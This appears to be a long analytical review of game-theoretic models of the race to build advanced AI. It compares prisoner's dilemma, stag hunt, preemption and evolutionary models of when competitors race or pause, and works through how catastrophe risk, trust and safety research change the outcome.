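| A race is more dangerous than its advocates say | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
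| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Between the two |
| Cooperation reduces the risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

Their reasons for thinking the danger is greater include wars to stop a rival's project, misuse, and loss of control. They also argue that a race weakens safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study AI at each level of ability. Testing a system for dangerous abilities achieves little if competition prevents the developer from stopping when the tests go badly.

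These arguments take up most of the paper's discussion of risk, but lowering P from 2 to 1 leaves racing as the dominant strategy and only makes both players worse off. The value of winning alone, T, matters more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower it because dominance may require a large lead, which rivals can prevent by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres. Racing is then no better than holding back against a restrained rival, but it is still better against a racer, so a player that doubts its rival even slightly will race. The game becomes a stag hunt only when they also raise R to reflect the benefits of cooperation and deterrence, which depend on agreements that do not yet exist.

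*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay published online in August 2026, gives a rule for when the race becomes a stag hunt instead. If nobody builds superintelligence, each side receives 0. A lone builder gains 1 if the technology works and loses C if it escapes control, which happens with probability q. Building alone is therefore better than mutual restraint only if q is below 1/(1 + C). If extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the risk exceeds 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

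Competitors who hold back give up more here than in the example at the start of this section, because they get no prize. With a 10% risk, C must therefore reach 9 instead of 4 before building alone stops being worthwhile.

The essay also points out, correctly, that the threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose, so fear of a rival's victory cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But such fear raises the trust needed. Suppose the risk is 20% and C is 9. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it is more than 44% sure that its rival will too. If losing is as bad as extinction, it must be more than 80% sure. When the risk is barely above the threshold, even a small doubt about the rival makes building the better choice.

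### When a moratorium is stable

Roussel and colleagues work out in more detail when two states would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence. The outcome depends on the 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins, the capability gap between leader and laggard, the winner's advantage (W), the cost of losing control (C) and technological uncertainty (σ). W is 1 if the loser of a safe race gets nothing and 0 if losing is as good as winning.

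The combinations produce four "worlds". In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. In Subversion the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the leader fears a catastrophe and the laggard sees a chance to overtake.

A state pauses if C is above a threshold, which is higher if the rival races. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these values.

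| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pause against a rival who pauses if C is above | Pause against a rival who races if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, the game changes from Preemption to Trust when C passes 1.6, and from Trust to Safe Harmony when C passes 8.9. Most of the range is a stag hunt because a second racer adds little danger. A state that races against an equal rival who pauses wins 82% of the time, which makes the overall risk of catastrophe about 12%. If the rival also races, the risk rises only to 15%.

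A capability gap can remove the need for trust. If the gap is 0.2 and the other values match the top row, the leader would win 88% of the time when both states choose the same policy. Both race if C is below 1.4. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Above 3.6, both pausing is the only stable outcome.

The model describes a moratorium less closely than its title suggests. In the model, states that both pause still finish the race, and one of them wins the whole advantage without any danger. A real moratorium would postpone that prize, perhaps for decades, so C would have to be larger to make it attractive. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always succeeds, and σ determines only how much luck affects who does.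 Their finding that uncertainty favours pausing therefore resembles the earlier finding of Emery-Xu and colleagues that races are safer when a small lead is less decisive.

The 15% figure is derived from surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If racing carried a 5% risk instead, equally capable states in the top row would pause against a restrained rival when C exceeded 2.9, a higher threshold, and against a racer when C exceeded 5.2, a lower one. Both changes follow from the assumption that a less dangerous race is also a slower one. A state is more tempted to overtake a restrained rival because the risk is smaller, but it also loses less by pausing while its rival races, because racing adds less speed.

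### The case that racing is dominant

Advocates of racing say that the winner will rule and that somebody is certain to try to win. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, writes of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. According to an essay from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance in it.

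On this view, stopping alone would help the rival. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that a unilateral ban on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues recount that the institute pointed to Alibaba, whose head announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after prominent scientists called for a prohibition in October 2025.

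This objection is strong against a country that stops alone, but most authors who favour restraint also advise against stopping without any assurance about what the rival will do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race regardless. The two camps differ over whether a country would still gain by racing if it knew that its rival had stopped. Advocates of racing think it would, because a lone winner would be free of any future threat, the benefits of AGI would arrive sooner, and safety researchers need advanced systems to study. If these gains exceed the expected harm from a disaster, T is larger than R and racing is dominant.

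*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues formally that universal acceleration is the only Nash equilibrium, even though all parties would prefer coordinated restraint. Part of the reasoning is that leaders see the loss of sovereignty or market position as certain and immediate, and catastrophe as only a future possibility, so cautious leaders race to avoid the certain loss. But that loss is certain only if the rival keeps racing. By itself, fear of that loss explains why a country would join a race but not why it would start one, as in a stag hunt.

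A model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues better supports the pessimists. Once the market exceeds a critical size, firms in the model race to build AGI even though they can recognise that achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

A few writers defend racing for a different reason. In the Perry World House collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable. If a race does bring stability, P may be larger than R. If racing is also each side's best choice, the game is deadlock.

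### Trust and the cost that leaders perceive

In a stag hunt, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but so is mutual racing, so restraint still requires trust. Katzke and Futerman think states could build that trust by monitoring one another. A project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres, which are visible by satellite, and states could separate them from ordinary civilian and military computing. They concede that monitoring would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train powerful systems with much less computing power.

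Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing can be self-fulfilling, because a country that races convinces its rival that restraint is hopeless. In July 2025 they argued that no real race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved freely between companies and countries. The companies' calls for pacing in September 2026 suggest that a race had begun by then.

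Restraint also depends on how bad leaders believe a disaster would be, whatever the true cost. Roussel and colleagues accept this and argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures that asked for a six-month pause in AI training, and a statement on extinction risk signed that year by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also cite a 2023 YouGov survey in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe.

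The polls are thin evidence for the claim. They measure public opinion, but the players in the model are governments. They also measure concern, whereas the model requires a comparison between the harm of a disaster and the value of winning. A person may be very worried about extinction and still think a Chinese victory would be almost as bad. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The Reuters/Ipsos survey that the paper cites as corroboration asked a different question, whether AI threatens humanity's future, and 61% said it did.

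Official action is better evidence, since it shows what governments are willing to do. Roussel and colleagues point to President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that followed. These measures required testing and information sharing, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead. The trend has also partly reversed. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI plan that July had "Winning the Race" in its title. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials may come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they consider falling behind a rival unacceptable.

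Executives who signed the statement on extinction risk from AI went on building more powerful systems. They may have thought the prize worth the risk, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Or they may have wanted to stop but expected their rivals to continue, as in a stag hunt without trust. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so observers cannot tell from the race alone which game the companies are in.

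Leaders may also disagree about the cost. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and judge it the same way, which they list as a limitation of their model. In the example at the start of this section, with a 15% risk when both race, suppose one leader puts C at 6 and the other puts it at 2. The second leader races whatever the first does. The first would hold back if the second did, but because 6 is below 8.5, the best reply to a racer is to race. Two leaders who both put C at 6 could avoid the race with enough trust, but monitoring won't help if one of them would race regardless of what the other does.

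## Whether fear of disaster can stop a race already under way

If a state's rival is about to deploy a dangerous technology anyway, the state can't make a disaster less likely by holding back and merely gives up the prize. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies this reasoning to the United States and China. According to the essay, nobody in a normal market would build a product with a 50% chance of exploding. But in a race for supremacy, one side gets the prize and both bear the danger, so each government comes to treat the danger as a "cost of doing business".

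### How the disaster cancels out

The formal version of this argument is a preemption game, in which each player can act at any moment and gains by acting first. Two states decide when to deploy AGI, which has a value V that changes over time. Deploying it costs k. With probability π it works as intended, and the first state to deploy takes all of V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe in which each state loses C. Waiting raises π by allowing more time for safety research, but a state that waits may be beaten to deployment by its rival.

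The state that deploys first expects πV − k − (1 − π)C, and the other expects −(1 − π)C. The catastrophe harms both states equally, so C drops out of the comparison, and a state prefers to lead whenever πV is greater than k. In the example below, k is 1 and π is 80%.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | First state's payoff if V = 2 | Other state's payoff if V = 2 | Leading beats following once V exceeds | Deploying has positive value once V exceeds |
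|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 10 | −1.4 | −2 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 100 | −19.4 | −20 | 1.25 | 26.25 |

The essay's author calls the range between the last two columns the "suicide region". When C is 10 and V is 2, a state that deploys expects to lose 1.4, but it deploys anyway because it would lose 2 if its rival deployed first. Raising C to 100 makes both payoffs much worse but leaves the difference between them at 0.6. A worse catastrophe widens the region because it raises the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile without changing the value at which the states deploy.

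In this account, nuclear deterrence differs because a state that refrains from a first strike survives, so its payoff from waiting is about 0 instead of −2. With the same numbers, it would strike only if V exceeded 3.75, and that threshold rises with the damage a war would do.

The author doubts some people's prediction that a smaller AI disaster, comparable to Chernobyl, would frighten governments into cooperating, because such an event would mainly raise their estimates of C, which does not affect the decision. It could help if it led governments to make unsafe developers pay or to share the prize.

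Fear of disaster could even speed up the race if each state believes it is the more careful one. Suppose each puts its own chance of avoiding catastrophe at 80% and its rival's at 70%. Each then believes that leading also lowers the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is worth 1 if the loss from a catastrophe, C, is 10, and 10 if C is 100. The states that fear a catastrophe most then have the strongest reason to deploy first.

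However, a warning disaster might show that the technology is less reliable than people thought. If it lowered π from 80% to 40%, then at V = 2 the advantage of leading would fall from 0.6 to −0.2, and neither state would want to go first. In this model, a warning can therefore delay deployment by showing that failure is likely, but not by showing only that failure would be terrible. C still cancels, so the delay would come from the smaller chance of winning anything.

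### If neither state deploys

The comparison between leading and following leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. Each would then receive 0, the model's baseline for measuring the loss from deployment. Suppose also that if both rush, each has an even chance of being first and the risk of catastrophe stays the same. For V = 2 and C = 10, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
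|---|---|---|
| Player waits | 0 | −2 |
| Player deploys | −1.4 | −1.7 |

These payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt. A state should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 18% likely to wait too. If C is 100, the threshold falls to 1.5%. The catastrophe cancels out of the choice between waiting and deploying only if the state is certain its rival will deploy. If it has any doubt, a larger C makes waiting more attractive.

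The choice is harder in a lasting race than in this table, because a state that waits now must also trust its rival in later rounds. The essay concludes that stopping the race cannot depend on trust. But the calculation shows only that fear cannot stop a state that already expects its rival to deploy, not where that expectation comes from or whether it is correct.

Some leaders of AI companies have described their position in terms that fit the stag hunt. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors were certain to join. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such statements are easy to make, but if they are sincere, these executives would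 rather have mutual restraint than win a race, and the obstacle is their doubt that rivals would also hold back.

### Two firms that can change speed

In the preemption game, the race ends as soon as one player deploys. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* instead models two firms that can change speed at any moment, choosing anything from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Each firm's capability grows at the speed it chooses, and each firm can see the other's capability. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g whatever the firms do.

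The danger depends on the frontier, the capability of the more advanced firm. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the level that safety knowledge allows. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard rate may rise as the frontier gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

A firm's profit is proportional to e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α and β are the rates of gain and loss introduced earlier. If α is 2 and β is 1, a firm's profit is multiplied by about 7.4 when it gains one unit of capability and divided by about 2.7 when its rival does. If both firms gain one unit, each firm's profit still grows by a factor of about 2.7.

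The two cutoffs given earlier, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, are easiest to derive when the hazard rate is a constant λ above the safe level. They come from comparing how fast a firm's profit grows with how much danger it faces.

Suppose the firms start equally advanced, at the limit of what is safe. If both race, each firm's profit grows at the rate α − β, but both face the hazard λ. If both pace, profit grows at only g(α − β), without danger. Racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth, so both firms prefer racing when λ is below that amount. The firms then cannot keep pacing forever, because either one can get at least the value of joint racing by racing alone.

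Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival never slows down. By pacing, the leader gives up (1 − g)α of growth, since the rival's progress hurts the leader whether or not it paces. The leader also escapes the hazard completely for a while, because its own capability sets the frontier and the rival behind it adds no danger. Pacing for a while is worthwhile when λ is above (1 − g)α.

The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, where β measures how much firms hurt each other. If β were zero, the cutoffs would coincide and trust would not matter. A larger β also lowers the first cutoff, because firms that take profit from each other gain less when they both speed up. Stronger rivalry therefore makes joint pacing possible at a lower level of danger.

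### The effective hazard and the worked case

The hazard rate need not be constant, so Fudenberg and Koh convert any hazard into an equivalent constant one. Let R be the value of both firms racing forever from the edge of safety, per unit of current profit, and let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits. The effective hazard is

λ_eff = 1/R − (r − α + β).

This is the constant hazard rate that would make racing worth the same as it is under the actual, changing hazard.

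In the worked case, α is 2, β is 1, g is one half and r is 3. The hazard rate rises by about 6.41 for each unit by which the frontier exceeds safety. R is then 0.3448, and the effective hazard is 2.9 − 2 = 0.9. If the firms discount profits at 10% a year, one unit of time is 30 years, and an effective hazard of 0.9 corresponds to 3% a year. Since the actual hazard starts at zero and keeps rising, racing firms would have about an 80% chance of a disaster within 30 years.

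Theorem 1 of the paper covers equilibria in which firms react only to their current positions. With these values it gives the following results.

| Effective hazard | In yearly terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 1.7% | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not. |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.7% to 3.3% | Racing and pacing are both equilibria. |
| Above 1 | Above 3.3% | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing from every position is not. |

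Fear does not stop the firms at a yearly hazard of 1.5%, which is in the first row, even though the probability of a disaster within 50 years would be 53%.

The worked case is in the middle row, so a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose a firm is at the edge of safety with a lead of 0.1. Racing at once is worth 0.3448. The firm can instead pace until the rival catches up, which takes 0.2 units of time, or six years on the scale above, and earn 0.150 without danger in that time. If the rival then keeps racing, the firm must race too, and what remains is worth 0.189. The total is 0.3396, which is less than the value of racing at once by the small shortfall mentioned earlier.

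If the rival starts pacing once it has caught up, the remainder is worth 0.220 and the total rises to 0.370, 7% more than racing. The leader's first move is the same whether or not the rival joins. The leader would gain more if the rival joined than it would lose if the rival did not, so it should try pacing if it thinks the probability that the rival will join is above about 17%.

### Threats, patience and safety research

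Firms can also make their behaviour depend on what has happened before. Fudenberg and Koh examine the grim trigger also used in the RAND model, with a permanent race as the punishment. They prove that firms starting level at the edge of safety can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each values it at least as much as permanent racing. This result assumes that the hazard rate never exceeds (1 − g)α, which ensures that the firms would carry out the threatened race.

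For a constant hazard rate, the condition is again that the hazard be at least (1 − g)(α − β). The grim trigger cannot sustain permanent pacing below that cutoff, because both firms prefer a race there and the threat of one does not deter them. At a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.4 and racing 0.345, so a firm that broke the agreement would lose about 14%. This calculation assumes that the rival notices at once, and pacing becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while.

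Cooperation between firms does not always lead to safety. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is in the middle range and firms are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing, accept some danger, and both earn more than they would by pacing. Two firms that trusted each other completely might therefore choose a riskier course than pacing, since they count only their own profits.

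Patience usually favours restraint, because racing becomes more dangerous as the frontier moves away from safety and a patient firm gives more weight to those later dangers. If the discount rate r falls from 3 to 2 in the worked case, the effective hazard rises from 0.9 to 1.12, which is above the upper cutoff, so racing from every position stops being an equilibrium. If the hazard rate is constant, patience makes no difference to either cutoff.

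Faster safety research also helps. In the worked case, raising g from one half to three quarters lowers the effective hazard from 0.9 to 0.54, because racing firms move away from safety more slowly. It also lowers the upper cutoff from 1 to 0.5, because firms gain less by going faster than safety. The effective hazard is now above the cutoff, so racing from every position is again no longer an equilibrium.

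With the payoffs of the worked case, if the hazard rises by less than 4 per unit of distance above safety, racing remains an equilibrium however fast safety research is (that is, for every value of g). Funding safety research can therefore make pacing possible without ensuring that firms choose it.

### When the frontier is already ahead of safety

These results are for firms that start at the limit of what is safe, but firms already in a race may be far past it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, technology too advanced for current safety knowledge remains dangerous while firms pause. They benefit from a pause only once safety knowledge catches up, and until then they face the danger without any growth in profit.

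Suppose two equally capable firms have the payoffs of the worked case and face a constant hazard of 3% a year whenever the frontier is ahead of safety. If safety research needs less than about 3.7 years to catch up, both firms are better off waiting for it and pacing afterwards. If it needs longer, they are better off racing forever. Doubling the hazard to 6% raises the limit only to 7.8 years. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, firms therefore race when safety is too far behind, even at levels of danger where they would have paced from the start.

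The limits are this short partly because the firms value only their own profits and discount them at 10% a year. The limits also depend on the hazard staying constant during the race. If the hazard kept rising, racing would be worth less and the firms would be willing to wait longer.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume instead that developing a technology is dangerous but using it is not. Stopping is permanent, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. In one example, two equally advanced firms can each raise their profit at a rate of 0.8 by developing further. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially as the technology advances, and no equilibrium takes the technology past 3.5 units, where the hazard reaches 0.8. If the hazard starts at 0.4, the limit is 1.7 units, and if it starts at 0.8, the firms never begin. Fear stops the race here because each firm sees immediately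 when the other stops, and if one stops at the limit, the other prefers to stop too.

Gan distinguishes state hazard, which accrues for every month that a powerful system is in use, from step hazard, which accrues with every gain in capability. A pause removes step hazard at once, but it removes state hazard only as safety knowledge improves. A race can therefore be stopped late if most of the danger from AI is step hazard, but if most of it is state hazard, there is a point after which profit-seeking firms would not agree to stop. Gan's baseline assumes that the danger is divided equally between the two, and no measurement supports any particular division.

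### How much one competitor's restraint lowers the danger

The pessimistic and optimistic models differ mainly in how much danger a competitor removes by holding back alone. In the preemption game, holding back removes none, because the rival deploys the same technology with the same chance of failure. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader who has reached the limit of safe development removes all the danger by holding back, but only until the rival catches up.

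The cancellation also applies to part of that second model. The danger depends only on the leader's capability, so a laggard cannot lower it by slowing down while the leader races, and neither can a firm that is level with a rival committed to racing. Each of these firms races for the reason given in the preemption game, and fear changes its behaviour only if its restraint will change the rival's. The cancellation does not apply to the leader, which can lower the danger by slowing down on its own.

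Gan's model falls between these extremes. Three labs each do their own research and each causes a third of the shared danger, so a lab that slows down can remove at most a third of it. At the start, all three put half of their computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan then fixes one lab's share of computing power for capability research at a lower level and works out how the other two respond.

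| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three adopt the lower share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The share of 0.06% in the last row would be best for the three labs jointly. A lab that adopts it alone almost stops its capability research, but the risk falls by only 18 points, compared with 69 if all three adopt it. The lab's own caution accounts for 14 of the 18 points, since the risk would have fallen to 61% even if its rivals had stayed at 50%. The other four points come from the rivals slowing down to 35%.

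The size of these effects depends on the starting figures. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. Gan also has each lab choose one fixed research share, so rivals cannot promise to slow down if the first lab does. This rules out the reciprocity that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and probably makes restraint by one lab look less useful than it would if labs could observe and respond to each other.

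The best model for AI depends partly on which systems could cause a disaster. If only the most advanced system could, the leader's restraint matters most and the other labs' restraint hardly matters. If any system above a certain capability level could, every lab's restraint matters, and the leader's matters less as more labs reach that level. Fear has the least effect when several rivals are about to deploy equally dangerous systems, as in the preemption game.

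The size of the lead also determines how long a leader can lower the danger alone. Suppose safety knowledge advances half as fast as capability can, and the leader is three months of full-speed work ahead. If the leader slows its capability work to match safety knowledge, a rival that never slows down will catch up in six months. In that time, the leader can show that it has slowed down and find out whether its rival will do the same.

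## The view that speed is sometimes the better choice: evolutionary models

In most of the models so far, speed matters only because it helps a competitor win. The Anh Han of Teesside University and collaborators also count the benefit of getting a technology sooner, and conclude that cutting precautions is sometimes better for the developers as a whole. The developers in their models copy whatever has worked well for others, rather than working out a best reply to their rivals.

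### How a behaviour spreads by copying

Evolutionary game theory comes from biology, where a trait spreads if the animals that carry it leave more offspring. In Han's models the population consists of about 100 developers, each with a fixed way of behaving, and imitation takes the place of reproduction. Each developer races against the others and earns an average payoff. From time to time one developer compares its payoff with another's and may switch to the other's behaviour. The probability that it switches is

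1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference)),

where the difference is how much more the other developer earns, and β measures how strongly payoffs influence the choice. If β is 0.1, a developer copies one that earns 10 more with a probability of 73%, and one that earns 10 less with a probability of 27%. Developers also try a behaviour at random now and then, so none disappears for good. The researchers calculate how much of the time each behaviour prevails in the long run.

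This method can choose between two equilibria. In a large population with two behaviours, the one that prevails is the one that earns more against a rival equally likely to use either. In the letters introduced earlier, holding back prevails when

R + S > T + P.

In a stag hunt, this is the same as requiring that a player need less than 50% trust in its rival to hold back.

The method suits races that developers run repeatedly, such as product launches. It suits a single race to a decisive technology less well, because developers cannot learn by imitation from an event that happens once.

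### The rules of the race

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts describe a race between two developers that must each complete W steps. A safe developer pays a cost c in every round and advances one step. An unsafe developer pays nothing and advances v steps, where v is the speed factor. In each round the two share an income b from the market in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish takes a prize B, which they split if they tie.

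An unsafe developer may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. This happens with probability q if the developer never takes precautions, and with proportionally lower probability if it sometimes does. In each round, there is also a probability f that somebody discovers its unsafe conduct and it loses that round's income.

Developers follow one of three strategies. Some always act safely, some always act unsafely, and copiers start safe and then repeat whatever their rival did in the previous round.

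### The two boundaries in a short race

In a short race the prize matters far more than the income along the way. In the main example, W = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1 and v = 1.5, so the prize is worth 100 per round and b and c hardly matter. Two safe developers finish together and earn 50 each per round. An unsafe developer with a safe rival finishes in 67 rounds and, if it avoids a setback, takes the whole prize, worth 150 per round. Two unsafe developers earn 75 each on the same condition. If q is 60%, the average payoffs are as follows.

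| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. More generally, an all-safe population earns more than an all-unsafe one when 1/2 > (1 − q)v/2, which simplifies to

q > 1 − 1/v.

Safe behaviour spreads when it earns more against an even mixture of rivals. A safe developer wins half the prize from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize from a safe rival and half from an unsafe one, but receives it faster and may lose it. The condition is therefore 1/2 > (1 − q)(v + v/2), or

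q > 1 − 1/(3v).

With v = 1.5 the two boundaries are 33% and 78%, and they divide races into three zones.

| Setback probability (q) | Zone | Game at a typical value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Innovation zone: unsafe behaviour spreads and pays better | Deadlock (q = 20%) |
| 33% to 78% | Dilemma zone: unsafe behaviour spreads, but safe behaviour would pay better | Prisoner's dilemma (q = 60%) |
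| Above 78% | Compliance zone: safe behaviour spreads and pays better | Stag hunt (q = 90%) |

Han and his co-authors argue that only the dilemma zone needs rules that enforce safety. In the innovation zone such rules would make the developers worse off, and in the compliance zone developers are careful without them.

The game becomes a stag hunt at a disaster risk of 67%, which is inside the dilemma zone. At 70%, being safe is a developer's best choice only if it is at least 82% sure that its rival will be safe too, so unsafe behaviour still spreads. At 90%, it needs to be only 18% sure.

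Copiers do not change these boundaries. An unsafe rival gains its decisive lead in the first round, so the copier has lost the prize by the time it responds. Monitoring does not help much either, because a developer that is found out loses some of its income along the way but not the prize.

A newer version of the race does give copying a role. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, add a strategy that opens unsafe and then copies the rival's last move. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. When developers attend closely to payoffs, always-unsafe behaviour prevails if the maximum setback probability is 10%, the new strategy prevails at 60%, and the copier that opens safe prevails at 90%. The outcome at 60% is still unsafe, because two developers who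 open unsafe and then copy each other never return to safety. The model accompanies a laboratory experiment with people, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) runs the same race with language models.

### Where the gain from speed comes from

The innovation zone depends on how the model counts payoffs. Two unsafe developers split the same prize of 10,000 as two safe ones, and they do better only because the model divides the prize by the number of rounds and they need a third fewer. If each race counts once, whatever its length, each developer expects 5,000 in a safe pair and 5,000 × (1 − q) in an unsafe pair. All-safe is then better at any setback probability above zero, and the innovation zone disappears.

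Dividing by rounds makes sense if developers start a new race as soon as the last one ends, since the faster ones then run three races in the time the others run two. But if a technology can be invented only once, getting it early makes it worth more, usually by less than 50%. Suppose a safe race takes five years and developers discount the future at 10% a year. An unsafe race takes three years and four months, which makes the prize worth 18% more, so unsafe behaviour is collectively better only when q is below about 15%.

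### The long race

In a long race, income along the way matters more than the distant prize. With W raised to a million, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and the payoffs depend on b and c. Two safe developers each earn 1 per round, which is half the market of 4, minus 1 for precautions. Two unsafe developers each earn 2, or 2 × (1 − q) after allowing for setbacks. If nobody monitors them, the pair does better when both are unsafe, provided q is below 50%.

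Copying works in a long race because losing the first round matters little. *To regulate or not* gives formulas under which copiers prevail over always-unsafe developers when q is above 25%. Between 25% and 50%, developers therefore tend to be careful, although they would earn more if everyone cut safety. Han and his co-authors conclude that promoting unsafe behaviour in this range would raise social welfare. Monitoring widens the range of q where this conflict arises. If unsafe developers have a one-half chance of being found out each round, always-safe developers prevail at every value of q, even though developers would earn more below 33% if everyone were unsafe. Han and his co-authors find that less monitoring would raise welfare there.

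The argument is weaker than its language of "speedy innovation" implies. In the long race, the two developers share a market of 4 however fast they go, so an all-unsafe population brings nobody a better or earlier product. Its only advantage is that each developer saves the cost of precautions. As the authors note, the speed factor does not appear in the condition for all-unsafe to be better. The result shows that precautions can cost developers more than they are worth to them, but it does not show that speed helps society.

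The payoff formulas also never include a setback for the copier, even though it skips precautions against an unsafe rival in every round after the first. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) state in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that only precautions omitted by the winning team raise the risk. The copier always finishes just behind, so its omissions don't count. If it ran the same risk as its rival, it would prevail only above 50%, exactly where all-safe becomes better, and what copiers do would no longer differ from what gives the higher payoff.

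### More teams and unequal teams

More competitors make a short race harder to keep safe. With N teams, a safe team wins a share of the prize only if all the others are safe too, and the share is then 1/N. An unsafe team shares the prize only with other unsafe teams. Adding up its share for every possible number of unsafe teams gives H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, so safe behaviour spreads only when

q > 1 − 1/(N × H × v).

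With v = 1.5, this boundary rises from 78% for two teams to 94% for five. The boundary above which teams get a higher payoff if they all play safe stays at 33%, so the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone almost disappears.

These results assume that every developer is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers on networks where each competes only with its neighbours. The results barely change on a grid where each developer has four neighbours. But on networks with a few hubs, meaning developers that compete with very many others, unsafe behaviour in short races becomes less common across much of the dilemma zone, though the zone does not disappear.

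The improvement vanishes when the researchers divide each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours. Hubs matter because they take part in more races, earn more in total and therefore attract more imitators. Cimpeanu and colleagues also make some hubs permanently safe. In a short race, this greatly reduces unsafe behaviour when q is 50%, and reduces it more gradually when q is 10%, where the model favours speed. In a long race, one permanently safe developer (0.1% of the population) at the largest hub is usually enough to make everyone safe, even where developers would earn more by taking risks.

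This suggests that regulators could concentrate on a few influential developers, but the value of doing so depends on whether real competitors form such a network. A handful of leading AI laboratories that all compete with one another look more like the population in which everyone interacts with everyone, which has no hub effect.

### When the loss is shared

In the basic model, a setback ruins only the developer that caused it, which is the largest difference from other race models, where an accident harms everyone. Han and colleagues defend this assumption by contrasting AI with climate change, saying that the risk from AI falls more on individual developers or users than on everyone collectively. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a survey by Han and others, repeats the argument and adds that many of the most severe risks may fall first on an AI system's own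 developers and immediate users. Even if this is true, it does not fully support the model, because users are not players in it. A setback that harms a company's customers reduces the company's payoff only to the extent that it leads to liability or lost reputation.

The supplement to *To regulate or not* tests a shared loss. When an unsafe developer suffers a setback, its safe rival also loses a fraction γ of what it earned in the race, from none (γ = 0) to all (γ = 1). The boundaries in the short race do not move. The paper presents this as a sign that its results are robust, but the boundaries stay where they are because the safe rival has so little to lose. It has already lost the prize, and its remaining income averages 0.6 per round when the prize is worth 100, so losing all of that income makes no visible difference.

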